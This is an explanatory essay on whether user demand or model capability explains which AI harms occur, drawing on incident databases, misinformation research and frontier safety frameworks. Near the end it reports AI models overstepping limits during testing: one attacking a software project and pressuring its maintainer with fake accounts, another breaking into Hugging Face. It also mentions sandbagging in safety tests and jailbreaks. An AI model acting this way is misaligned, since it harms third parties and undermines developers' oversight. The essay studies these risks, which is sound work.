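# Does user demand decide which AI harms occur?

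## What the question means

In discussions of harm from artificial intelligence (AI), user demand means what people want from an AI system strongly enough to act on. Some writers think it explains why certain harmful uses have become common while others remain rare. Others attribute the difference to what the systems can do or to how companies design their products. A developer's view on this affects whether they study what people try to do with a model or test what the model can do.

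AI harms cluster in certain uses of the technology, and the dispute is about why. One general-purpose language model can draft a phishing email, a forged reference, election propaganda or a threatening letter without being rebuilt between tasks. If technical possibility were all that mattered, one might expect the damage to be spread fairly evenly over whatever the systems do well. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic media, argues that researchers built detectors for one category of harm while the large-scale damage occurred in another.

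### What the incident records hold

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, counted the harms in 499 publicly reported incidents. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. The researchers combined two public collections, the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news reports, and the similar AIAAIC repository. They kept only cases where a generative system was at fault. They excluded the larger monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) because software compiles it automatically and it defines an incident more broadly. Two of the researchers practised together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure.

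Li and colleagues sort harms into 41 kinds, and eight of these make up about two-thirds of all the harm labels they assigned. Impersonation or identity theft is the most common, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation with 95. Cyberattacks account for 11 and loss of life for 5. In 301 incidents, or 60%, at least one contributing failure was in how somebody used the system, and in 198 the use was malicious. Hallucination, when a model produces confident but false statements, contributed to 56. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked video. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all types of AI found that most harm fell on the person interacting with the system and that little of it was malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself.

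These figures need some discounting. Where a report did not establish the outcome, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot talked its user into having a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. A bigger problem is how cases reach the databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise the part AI played in it and record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never gets through.

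Companies do little to fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,001 distinct incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of those 1,901 incidents in their filings.

Incident databases can miss far more cases than they record. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage data that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year.

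The number of recorded AI incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, then passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such totals combine how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often a use does harm.

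The clustering may partly reflect what newspapers choose to report, since faked celebrities make good stories. But the press also favours dramatic events, so a mass poisoning planned with a chatbot would have a good chance of entering the record. The scarcity of such cases is therefore some evidence that they are rare, though it is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments may suppress terrorism cases and failed attackers do not announce themselves.

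### Four terms

Demand, as defined above, includes only wants that lead to action, so idly wondering whether a chatbot could forge a signature does not count. Capability is what a competent person can get a system to do. Access is whether a person who wants an outcome can reach a tool that will deliver it, given price, skill, rules and safeguards. Realized harm is harm that has happened to someone, not harm that a test has shown to be possible.

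An AI capability can exist well before most people have access to it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic fakes surged only after "nudify" apps became widely available. Incident databases also include possible harms alongside realized ones. Hoffmann reports that most of the attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments. In one, researchers demonstrated, without hurting anyone, that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic.

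### Whose want, and whose harm

Sometimes the user wants the harm itself. For example, groups of trolls have mass-flagged minority creators' posts on TikTok so that the platform's moderation software would remove the videos.

Perhaps more often, users want something other than the harm and hurt somebody in getting it. Several magazines closed their online submission portals after a flood of poor machine-written stories. The senders presumably wanted a sale or a byline, and the weeks editors lost were a side effect. A fraudster likewise wants the money, and would be just as happy if the victim never felt the loss.

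Users can also want something that hurts them. A student who has a chatbot write every essay gets the essays but may not learn, and some people who use companion chatbots for friendship or romance may likewise be harmed by getting what they want. Public databases are nearly useless for judging how common this is. Li and colleagues found one incident of addiction and one of over-reliance among their 499. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, offers the likely explanation that dependency builds up slowly and rarely produces a reportable event.

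The same kind of output can fit more than one of these descriptions. One person might make a sexual deepfake (a sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI and without their consent) for private arousal, and another might make one to humiliate a classmate. The difference matters for prevention because an image of an invented person might satisfy the first maker but wouldn't help the second humiliate the classmate.

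In many cases the demand comes from an organisation rather than a user. Starbucks wanted to lower labour costs when it introduced software that set shifts from predicted store traffic, and its staff got schedules that changed at short notice and weekly hours that varied widely. Critics have accused the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India of rigging their search rankings to favour their own products. Armies buy targeting systems to do harm, and may use them lawfully. A study of what the public asks of chatbots would miss these cases.

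Some AI harms occur even though nobody wants them. Faulty facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests in at least eleven recorded incidents. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted hours of home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the needs of more than 19% of the people in the programme. The error was discovered only when a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software.

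Hoffmann takes these last examples, and those of Starbucks, the marketplaces and the armies, from the AI Incident Database, and groups six mechanisms of harm by whether the harm was intended. The three intentional mechanisms are harm by design, where the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose; misuse, where a user turns a system against its developer's intentions; and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as planned but causes harm because of where somebody deployed it, as at Starbucks. In a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failures were involved in 89, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders rarely know which model a product uses. This gap matters for the study of demand because it leaves open whether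 users adapted a general tool to their purpose or a developer saw a market and built for it.

Harm from failures depends on the number of uses, the chance that the system gets it wrong, and the damage each error does, so a more capable system that is also more reliable does less harm per use. When a system is misused, greater reliability increases the harm. This distinction bears on Hoffmann's conclusion that risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann argues this from cases, many of which involve modest single-purpose software, and takes computing power as the usual stand-in for capability. The cases are good evidence that less powerful systems also cause harm, but weaker evidence on whether a particular misuse has to wait until some system can perform it.

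### A simple model

For harms that do begin with a user's want, a product of four factors keeps the explanations apart:

harm from a use = people who want it and would act × share of them with access × chance of success × harm per success

Demand is the number of people who want to cause the harm and would act on it. An AI's capability mainly affects their chance of success, which also depends on the user's skill and the target's defences. The formula is based on one attempt per person, which is wrong for anyone who automates. A single fraudster with the right software can make thousands of attempts, so for such uses one should count attempts instead of people.

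The model has a precursor in criminology called routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. According to the theory, a crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen between 1947 and 1974, when the country was growing richer. They argued that prosperity had multiplied the opportunities for crime, so crime could rise even if the number of people willing to steal did not. Cars let offenders travel, people spent more time away from home, and their homes held more goods that were worth stealing and light enough to carry.

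Here, the motivated offender corresponds to demand. The guardian is anything that denies access or stops an attempt, such as a model's refusal or a bank's fraud check. The suitability of the target affects both the chance of success and the harm that follows. Cohen and Felson listed conditions that must coincide. Multiplying them also assumes that harm is proportional to each.

On that assumption, no single factor is the cause of a harm. If any factor is zero, there is no harm, and halving any factor halves the harm. We therefore can't say whether demand or capability produced a given harm, just as we can't say whether a field's area comes from its length or its width.

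### Two readings of "deciding factor"

The difference in area between two fields can be explained, however. If the fields are equally wide, the larger one is larger because it is longer. In the same way, "deciding factor" makes sense if it means whatever explains a difference. That difference could be between two harms at a single time, or it could be the change in one harm over time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 1,000,000 people want an image tool for use A and 1,000 want it for use B. One in ten people in each group has access and tries once, and each success does one unit of harm. The tool then improves, and its success rate rises from 1% to 90% for both uses.

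| | People who want it | Harm at 1% success | Harm at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Use B | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |

Use A does 1,000 times as much harm as use B both before and after the improvement, entirely because of demand. The improvement in capability accounts for all of the ninetyfold growth in both harms. People who say demand decides and people who say capability decides could therefore both be right about this tool.

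Growth in use, rather than capability, will sometimes drive change over time. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025. Conversations that went badly increased only 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million, because better safeguards had made each conversation less likely to go badly. The estimate is rough, since it extends figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to every other chatbot.

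When several factors change together, logarithms can divide the growth among them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose the improved tool in the invented example attracts a second million people to use A. Harm then reaches 180,000 units, 180 times the starting figure, and on the logarithmic scale the success rate accounts for about 87% of the growth and demand for 13%. The second million may have had the want all along and waited for a tool that could easily satisfy it, which is latent demand. Or the product may have created or strengthened the want, which is induced demand. Both count as demand in this calculation, although neither group would have come without the improvement.

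Severity, which a plain count of incidents leaves out, can also reverse the ranking. If each success in use B did 10,000 times as much damage as a success in use A, then after the improvement B would do ten times as much harm as A, even though B is much rarer.

Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know the limiting factor, which is the condition whose change would alter the amount of harm most if the others stayed the same. Because harm is proportional to every factor, which one is limiting depends on how much each can still change, and that shifts as a technology matures. When the image tool succeeded 1% of the time, improving it could have multiplied the harm by up to a hundred. At a 90% success rate, further improvement can increase the harm by at most a ninth, while wider access could still multiply it by ten.

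## The view that demand decides

On the demand view, new technology mostly serves wants people already have, so common harms come from widely shared wants. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued this in detail about YouTube. Journalists and some scholars had blamed the site's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each viewer sees, for drawing moderate viewers to the far right. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, propose instead that many of these viewers already had such tastes but had nothing to watch that matched them.

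### An audience in waiting

Munger and Phillips ask separately why people make extreme videos and why others watch them. On the supply side, YouTube lets people produce videos cheaply. One person can sometimes make an hour of video in an hour, and can earn money from advertising, monthly donations or viewers who pay to send the host a message during a live broadcast. The recommender system helps small channels find an audience. On the demand side, they point to unemployment, isolation and distrust of mainstream institutions, and to people with hours to spare who would rather watch than read.

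Munger and Phillips collected data on about 26,000 videos from 35 right-wing channels. They sorted the channels into Conservatives, the "Alt-Lite" and the openly white-nationalist "Alt-Right", and treated uploads as a sign of supply and views as a sign of demand. Viewership of the two more extreme groups rose between 2013 and 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though those channels uploaded more in 2017 and 2018. YouTube did not begin its announced demotion of far-right videos until January 2019. Munger and Phillips suggest that many conservatives had watched extreme channels because nothing closer to their views was available, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived. They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that earlier changes to the recommender system might have caused the fall.

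They also became more cautious about the audience. In a 2019 draft, which Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, they wrote that "the audience already existed", but in the published article they wrote only that it "could have already existed".

If this account is right, supply limited far-right viewing before YouTube, because there was an audience but no programmes for it. Cheap video then increased viewing, while people's tastes determined which new channels benefited. Demand would therefore explain the differences between channels better than it explains the growth in viewing over time.

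### Why more misinformation may not find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that "the consumption of misinformation is mostly limited by demand and not by supply". They reason that the extra supply from generative AI could spread misinformation further only if it was already scarce or if people wanted some that they couldn't find, and they think neither is true. Misinformation was already cheap to make, is rarely behind a paywall and often goes unnoticed. People who want it care more about the broad story it supports than about the details, so existing material easily satisfies them. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. That group differs from other users in its low trust in institutions and strong partisanship, rather than in having better access.

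Better fakes might still draw readers away from honest sources, but the same tools help journalists, and people consume far more reliable news than misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Simon and Altay make a similar case about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

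Their argument about quantity is the strongest because it does not depend on how good the models are. Their doubts about personalised persuasion rest partly on the limits of 2023 models, which had no direct information about their readers. They also assume, with little argument, that AI will not increase the demand for misinformation. Most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, as they acknowledge.

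This argument concerns demand from readers, who may never use an AI system. Propagandists are the ones using the generator, and they do seem to want it, since political manipulation was the second most common harm in Li and colleagues' count of incidents. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt only that the extra material will reach and influence many people.

Their test can give the opposite answer for sexual deepfakes. Making a convincing one once took skills that most people lacked, so an easy-to-use tool could satisfy unmet demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves worry that alarm about misinformation will overshadow non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams.

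### One email, two purposes

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop phishing with email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

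Safety engineers in other fields already think about context in this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically considers dangers beyond any one application. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this by allowing exceptions, such as AI-made sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

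In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to society. They write that harms such as growing inequality and mass surveillance arise from people and organisations using AI "to advance their own interests", with AI amplifying existing instabilities. Later that year, they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which describes a long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society. They cite failed forecasts in support. Many people had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign that it had, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. They say that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the technology remarkably well, but not its social effects.

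These failures are evidence against predicting harm from capability alone. They don't show that predictions based on demand would have been more accurate, and hardly anyone seems to have foreseen how many people would want an AI companion.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that demand decides either. The defences they recommend work by reducing an attacker's chance of success. They made this clearer in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted their view of AI and jobs but not their view of AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They concede that an attacker, unlike a company, need not reorganise before using a new tool.

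### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole case for demand, but one can assemble it from their claims:

- AI capability is general, and many people share it.
- The harms that actually occur fall into a few kinds.
- The differences between common and rare harms match differences in what people want.
- Demand therefore explains which harms occur.

The claim about capability is strongest for writing. A model that can write a marketing email can write a phishing email, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. The claim is weaker for weapons, because wide access to a chatbot does not provide everything an attacker needs. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that a would-be bioterrorist can find information online but still has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and spread the pathogen.

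Harms are concentrated in a few categories, though how much so depends partly on how the categories are drawn. Li and colleagues count impersonation and identity theft as one category, and separating them would make the harms look more evenly spread. This does little to weaken the argument, which requires only that some harms be much more common than others.

The main argument for this view is that the most common harms match the most common wants. Fraud is common and mass poisoning is rare, and far more people want money than want to poison a city. But fraud is also much easier. When the most popular wants are also the easiest to satisfy, counting harms can't show whether demand or difficulty decides which harms occur. That would take cases such as a popular want that no tool can satisfy or an easy harm that hardly anyone wants.

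Simon, Altay and Mercier hold a view close to this. They argue that conspiracy theories are easy to find online across the world but more popular in more corrupt countries. If supply is similar, demand must account for the difference. But supply may differ even if the theories are equally easy to find online, because people in some countries may also hear them every week from a local politician or newspaper.

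### The circularity objection

No evidence could count against the claim that people use face-swapping apps because they want to if the number of users is taken as proof that they want to. Demand measured this way would match use in every case, so the thesis would be true by definition.

Measuring demand by use also hides the other causes of harm. When the hypothetical image tool described earlier became more reliable, its successful uses rose ninetyfold. An analyst who measured demand by successful uses would report that demand had risen ninetyfold, although what users wanted had not changed.

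The view counts in Munger and Phillips depend on more than demand, since a view requires a video and some way of coming across it as well as a willing viewer. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that they can't fully separate viewers' interest from the influence of the recommender system. The counts also change over time, and by May 2020 old Conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier trends were hard to make out.

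Their account also fits too many outcomes. When uploads to extreme channels and views of them rose together, the new videos could have been meeting a latent demand. When uploads rose and views fell, viewers could have been moving to something closer to their tastes. The fall in views does show that uploading more extreme videos is not enough to get people to watch them. Showing that the tastes came first would require knowing what viewers wanted before they started watching.

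Toddlers are an extreme case. In 2017 the writer James Bridle described thousands of disturbing children's videos on YouTube, including some in which the cartoon character Peppa Pig ate her father or drank bleach. Munger (2024) points out in *The YouTube Apparatus* that a small child's tap on a thumbnail still registers as audience demand, and that producers respond to it.

Defining demand as a want strong enough to act on does not make the thesis circular, because people can act on a want and fail to satisfy it. They may search for a tool that doesn't exist, or ask a chatbot for something and get a refusal.

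### Measuring demand without counting use

Surveys can reach people who have never had a tool, so they can detect a want before any product satisfies it. They are poor at detecting wants that people are ashamed of. Munger and Phillips note that faulty memory and the wish to look good distort self-reports about media use, and the second problem is presumably worse when the act is a crime. Surveys also tend to capture what people say they want on reflection, which can differ from what they do.

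Search volume is closer to behaviour. If many people search for a kind of tool before anyone has released one, that is good evidence of latent demand. But journalists, victims and curious people search too, and press coverage can increase searches without adding offenders. Munger and Phillips looked at search results instead, checking which channels appeared among the 100 most-viewed results for terms such as "feminism". This shows what a searcher might find, but not how many people searched.

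Offers of money indicate how strongly people want something. A reward for software that nobody has written yet is especially useful evidence because no seller has influenced it. An ordinary sale price also reflects supply, so it can fall while demand holds steady. Payments also don't measure demand among people who would use a tool only if it were free. The YouTube personality Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from his donation page before he closed it. This is evidence of intense demand among his paying supporters but not among his other viewers.

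For chatbots, refused requests are perhaps the best measure of demand, since they record what people tried to get and did not receive. But they miss people who never asked because they expected a refusal, and they include requests from researchers testing the safeguards and repeated attempts by single users, who may try fifty wordings. They also miss requests that look innocent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, most of a fraudster's requests will look like requests for ordinary emails, so refusals will understate the demand for fraud more than the demand for explicit images, for example. Developers hold these records, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked.

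### When supply changes what people want

All these measures are most useful before a product is released, because afterwards they may measure demand that the product itself created. Horta Ribeiro raised a version of this problem in a reply to Munger and Phillips. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had found that many people who commented on Alt-Right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. Horta Ribeiro argued that a hidden population of white supremacists could not explain this movement, and that extreme channels seemed to be drawing in new people.

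The movement is consistent with either explanation. Someone who already had far-right sympathies might have begun with milder channels because they were easier to find, and comments don't show what a person believed at the start. Horta Ribeiro says it is unclear how much of the rise in fringe content was due to the political climate, YouTube's suitability for niche material, or its algorithm.

Horta Ribeiro also suspected that bans explained the fall in views, since YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed Alt-Right channels. The suspicion is partly reasonable, but at least two banned channels were in Munger and Phillips's original data and were missing only from their second collection, in 2020.

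Munger still rejects the idea that the recommender system traps passive viewers, but now argues that "producers and consumers are radicalizing each other". Creators track their views, likes and comments and make more of what does well, and viewers' beliefs may change with what they watch. Munger expects the effect on creators to be larger, because most viewers get only a fraction of their media from YouTube. On this account, "demand creates its own supply", but what creators have already supplied also partly shapes what people want.

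Munger goes further and holds that no real audience exists apart from its measurement. When the ratings company Nielsen introduced new television meters, a campaign group warned that the meters would undercount minority viewers and that broadcasters would then make fewer programmes for those viewers. The example supports the claim that producers respond to measured demand. It doesn't show that viewers have no tastes of their own, and the campaigners' complaint made sense only if viewers had such tastes.

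Munger declines to estimate how much supply and demand each contribute. Even if audience demand explained 75% of the variation in what YouTube channels discuss, that figure would apply only to those channels at that time. Feedback of this kind also complicates any calculation that multiplies demand by access and the chance of success, because changing one factor may change the others. It is probably safe to treat demand as fixed for the first weeks after a model's release. Over several years, however, a product can increase the demand it serves, and figures collected after its release cannot then show that the demand came first.

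## The view that capability decides

On the capability view, the worst harms from AI depend mainly on what the systems enable people to do. Its supporters argue that a few people will always want to commit mass murder, and that the difficulty of doing so is what has held them back. They apply the view mostly to catastrophes and say less about why some everyday harms are more common than others. The view underlies the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers the companies test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous.

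### From a harm to a threshold

Each framework relies on threat models, which are structured accounts of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way. A threat model begins with a harm severe enough to justify the effort. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), such a harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

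Analysts then identify the steps that lead to the harm. A biological attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 1% chance of working out a method, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, then a 5% chance of completing the rest. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A chatbot that raised the first figure to 50% would raise the overall chance to 1 in 200, fifty times as high. Guaranteeing the materials instead would raise it only fivefold. Analysts therefore look for the step that stops most people and set the capability threshold there.

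For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the policy's threshold if a team can use it instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

The company then tests its models against the threshold. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a poor result may only mean that they asked badly. OpenAI also considers the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

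A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for models at its "Critical" level. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse.

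OpenAI went through this process with its GPT-6 Astra model. In August 2026 it paused work on the model because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

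According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

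### Who the companies expect to misuse a model

The frameworks describe attackers by their skill and resources. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns "novices" with some relevant training. Its Critical threshold concerns experts developing something new, or a model that could do the whole job without human help.

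Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the weapons threshold concerns attackers with low to medium resources. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered its framework out of date, although OpenAI still used it to classify Astra in September.

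None of these thresholds includes an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, but the number of users does affect the companies' reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for models that could help with known weapons need not cover theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the model would not change the risk much. This argument depends on access and, implicitly, on demand, because more users increase the danger only if each of them might want a weapon.

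### Uplift

Uplift is how much a system adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. A chatbot that explains how a poison works provides almost none to someone who could look it up in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that testers usually stop once a model has produced something harmful, without checking what a determined person could have done with a search engine.

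They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools, people who also have the AI, and the AI working alone. The last comparison shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Uplift is then a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

In the invented weapons example, the uplift is 50. Real trials have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and people's performance may not carry over to the dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would design trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

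A ratio does not show how much extra harm to expect. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 50%, or from 0.01% to 0.05%, the increase is fivefold. In 1,000 attempts, the first rise adds 400 successes and the second adds 0.4. If people could not do the task at all before, the ratio is infinite, however small their new chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

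Much also depends on which tools count as already available. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread. A fixed date prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. If each of four successive models raised an amateur's chance of success by half, none would look alarming beside its predecessor, but together they would raise it about fivefold.

Comparing a model with today's tools is more useful for deciding whether to release it. Withholding the model prevents little harm if an equally helpful rival is free to download. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given other companies' models.

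### A few people among a billion

The main argument for focusing on capability is that an AI system with a huge number of users can be dangerous even if only a tiny share of them would use it to do serious harm. If a billion people use a system and one in ten million of them would attempt a massacre, that is 100 people. A survey of 10,000 users would almost certainly miss them.

Suppose each of those 100 tries once. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 at the amateur's original 1-in-10,000 chance, and 0.5 with the chatbot's help. If a successful attack kills 5,000 people, expected deaths rise from 50 to 2,500, although nobody's wishes have changed. As with use B in the earlier example, a rare harm can still have a large expected toll if it is severe enough.

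Demand still matters in this calculation. If only one person in a billion would make the attempt, rather than one in ten million, the chatbot's help would lead to 0.005 expected attacks, a hundredth as many. Both shares are illustrations, and the real one is unknown. It is presumably much smaller than the share of people who ask a chatbot about weapons in a moment of anger, since an attack takes months of work. The stronger argument for the capability view is that a new model could multiply an amateur's chance of success within a year, while the number of would-be mass murderers is unlikely to grow nearly as fast.

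Severity is easy to exaggerate. Assuming 5 million deaths instead of 5,000 multiplies the expected harm by a thousand without any new evidence. OpenAI partly guards against this by requiring analysts to identify a plausible causal path to a severe harm. This excludes scenarios with no mechanism, but it doesn't establish how likely the others are.

### Dangers with no record

Incident databases record what people did with earlier models, so they are a poor guide to what people might do with a new one. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

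A short record without disasters is also weak evidence. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, three years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Attacks that kill thousands of people and happen once a decade on average would usually not appear in three years of data.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research so much that capabilities improve at twice the usual pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and Anthropic's overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold.

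Acting early leaves more time to prepare, but it relies on forecasts. Forecasts of AI's social effects have a poor record, including the failed predictions about elections.

### Harms nobody wants

A study of what users want could not predict a harm that a model causes against everyone's wishes. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

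During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The break-in supports the case for studying capability, but it also shows that a company can misjudge its own model's capabilities and omit the safeguards the model needed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR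 is right, capability was the limiting factor for this kind of harm in mid-2026, and the risk could rise as models improve even if nobody's wishes change.

Capability alone does not predict these harms either. A model able to sabotage a company might never try, so testers also need to know what it tends to do. To cause harm, the model would need the opportunity as well. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Organisations give models that access because they want work done, so demand for ordinary automation affects how much damage a misaligned model could do.

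### When to restrict a capability

Restricting a capability also affects people who would use it well. If 100 of a billion users are dangerous, a filter that stops 99 of them but wrongly blocks one in a thousand other users will block about a million innocent people. The fewer users want to do harm, the more innocent people a filter blocks for each dangerous one it stops.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the share of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit it removes. For example, if a tool does 100 units of good and 10 of harm, a filter that removes 60% of the harm and 3% of the benefit prevents 6 units of harm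 and loses 3 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile. If the filter removed 12% of the benefit instead, it would lose 12 units of benefit to prevent the same 6 units of harm, and it would not be worthwhile.

Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on capability, which include limits on who can use a model, as a blunt tool because a developer usually can't tell how someone will use an answer. They generally prefer to limit the damage later or punish the offender, as societies do with most crimes. They favour restricting capabilities when those measures are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted.

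The design of poisons meets these conditions. A chemical attack is hard to defend against, and punishment comes too late for the victims. In 2021, two researchers used drug-discovery software on an old laptop to generate a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such software behind an online service that can filter and log what it produces. They add that controls on ingredients and manufacturing probably matter even more. An updated version of their paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), gives screening DNA orders as an example.

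They are less hopeful about restricting phishing emails, for much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor. But they consider apps designed to undress people in photographs a clear case for restriction, because such apps do more harm than good. So there can be a case for restricting a capability even if it could not cause a catastrophe and many people want to use it.

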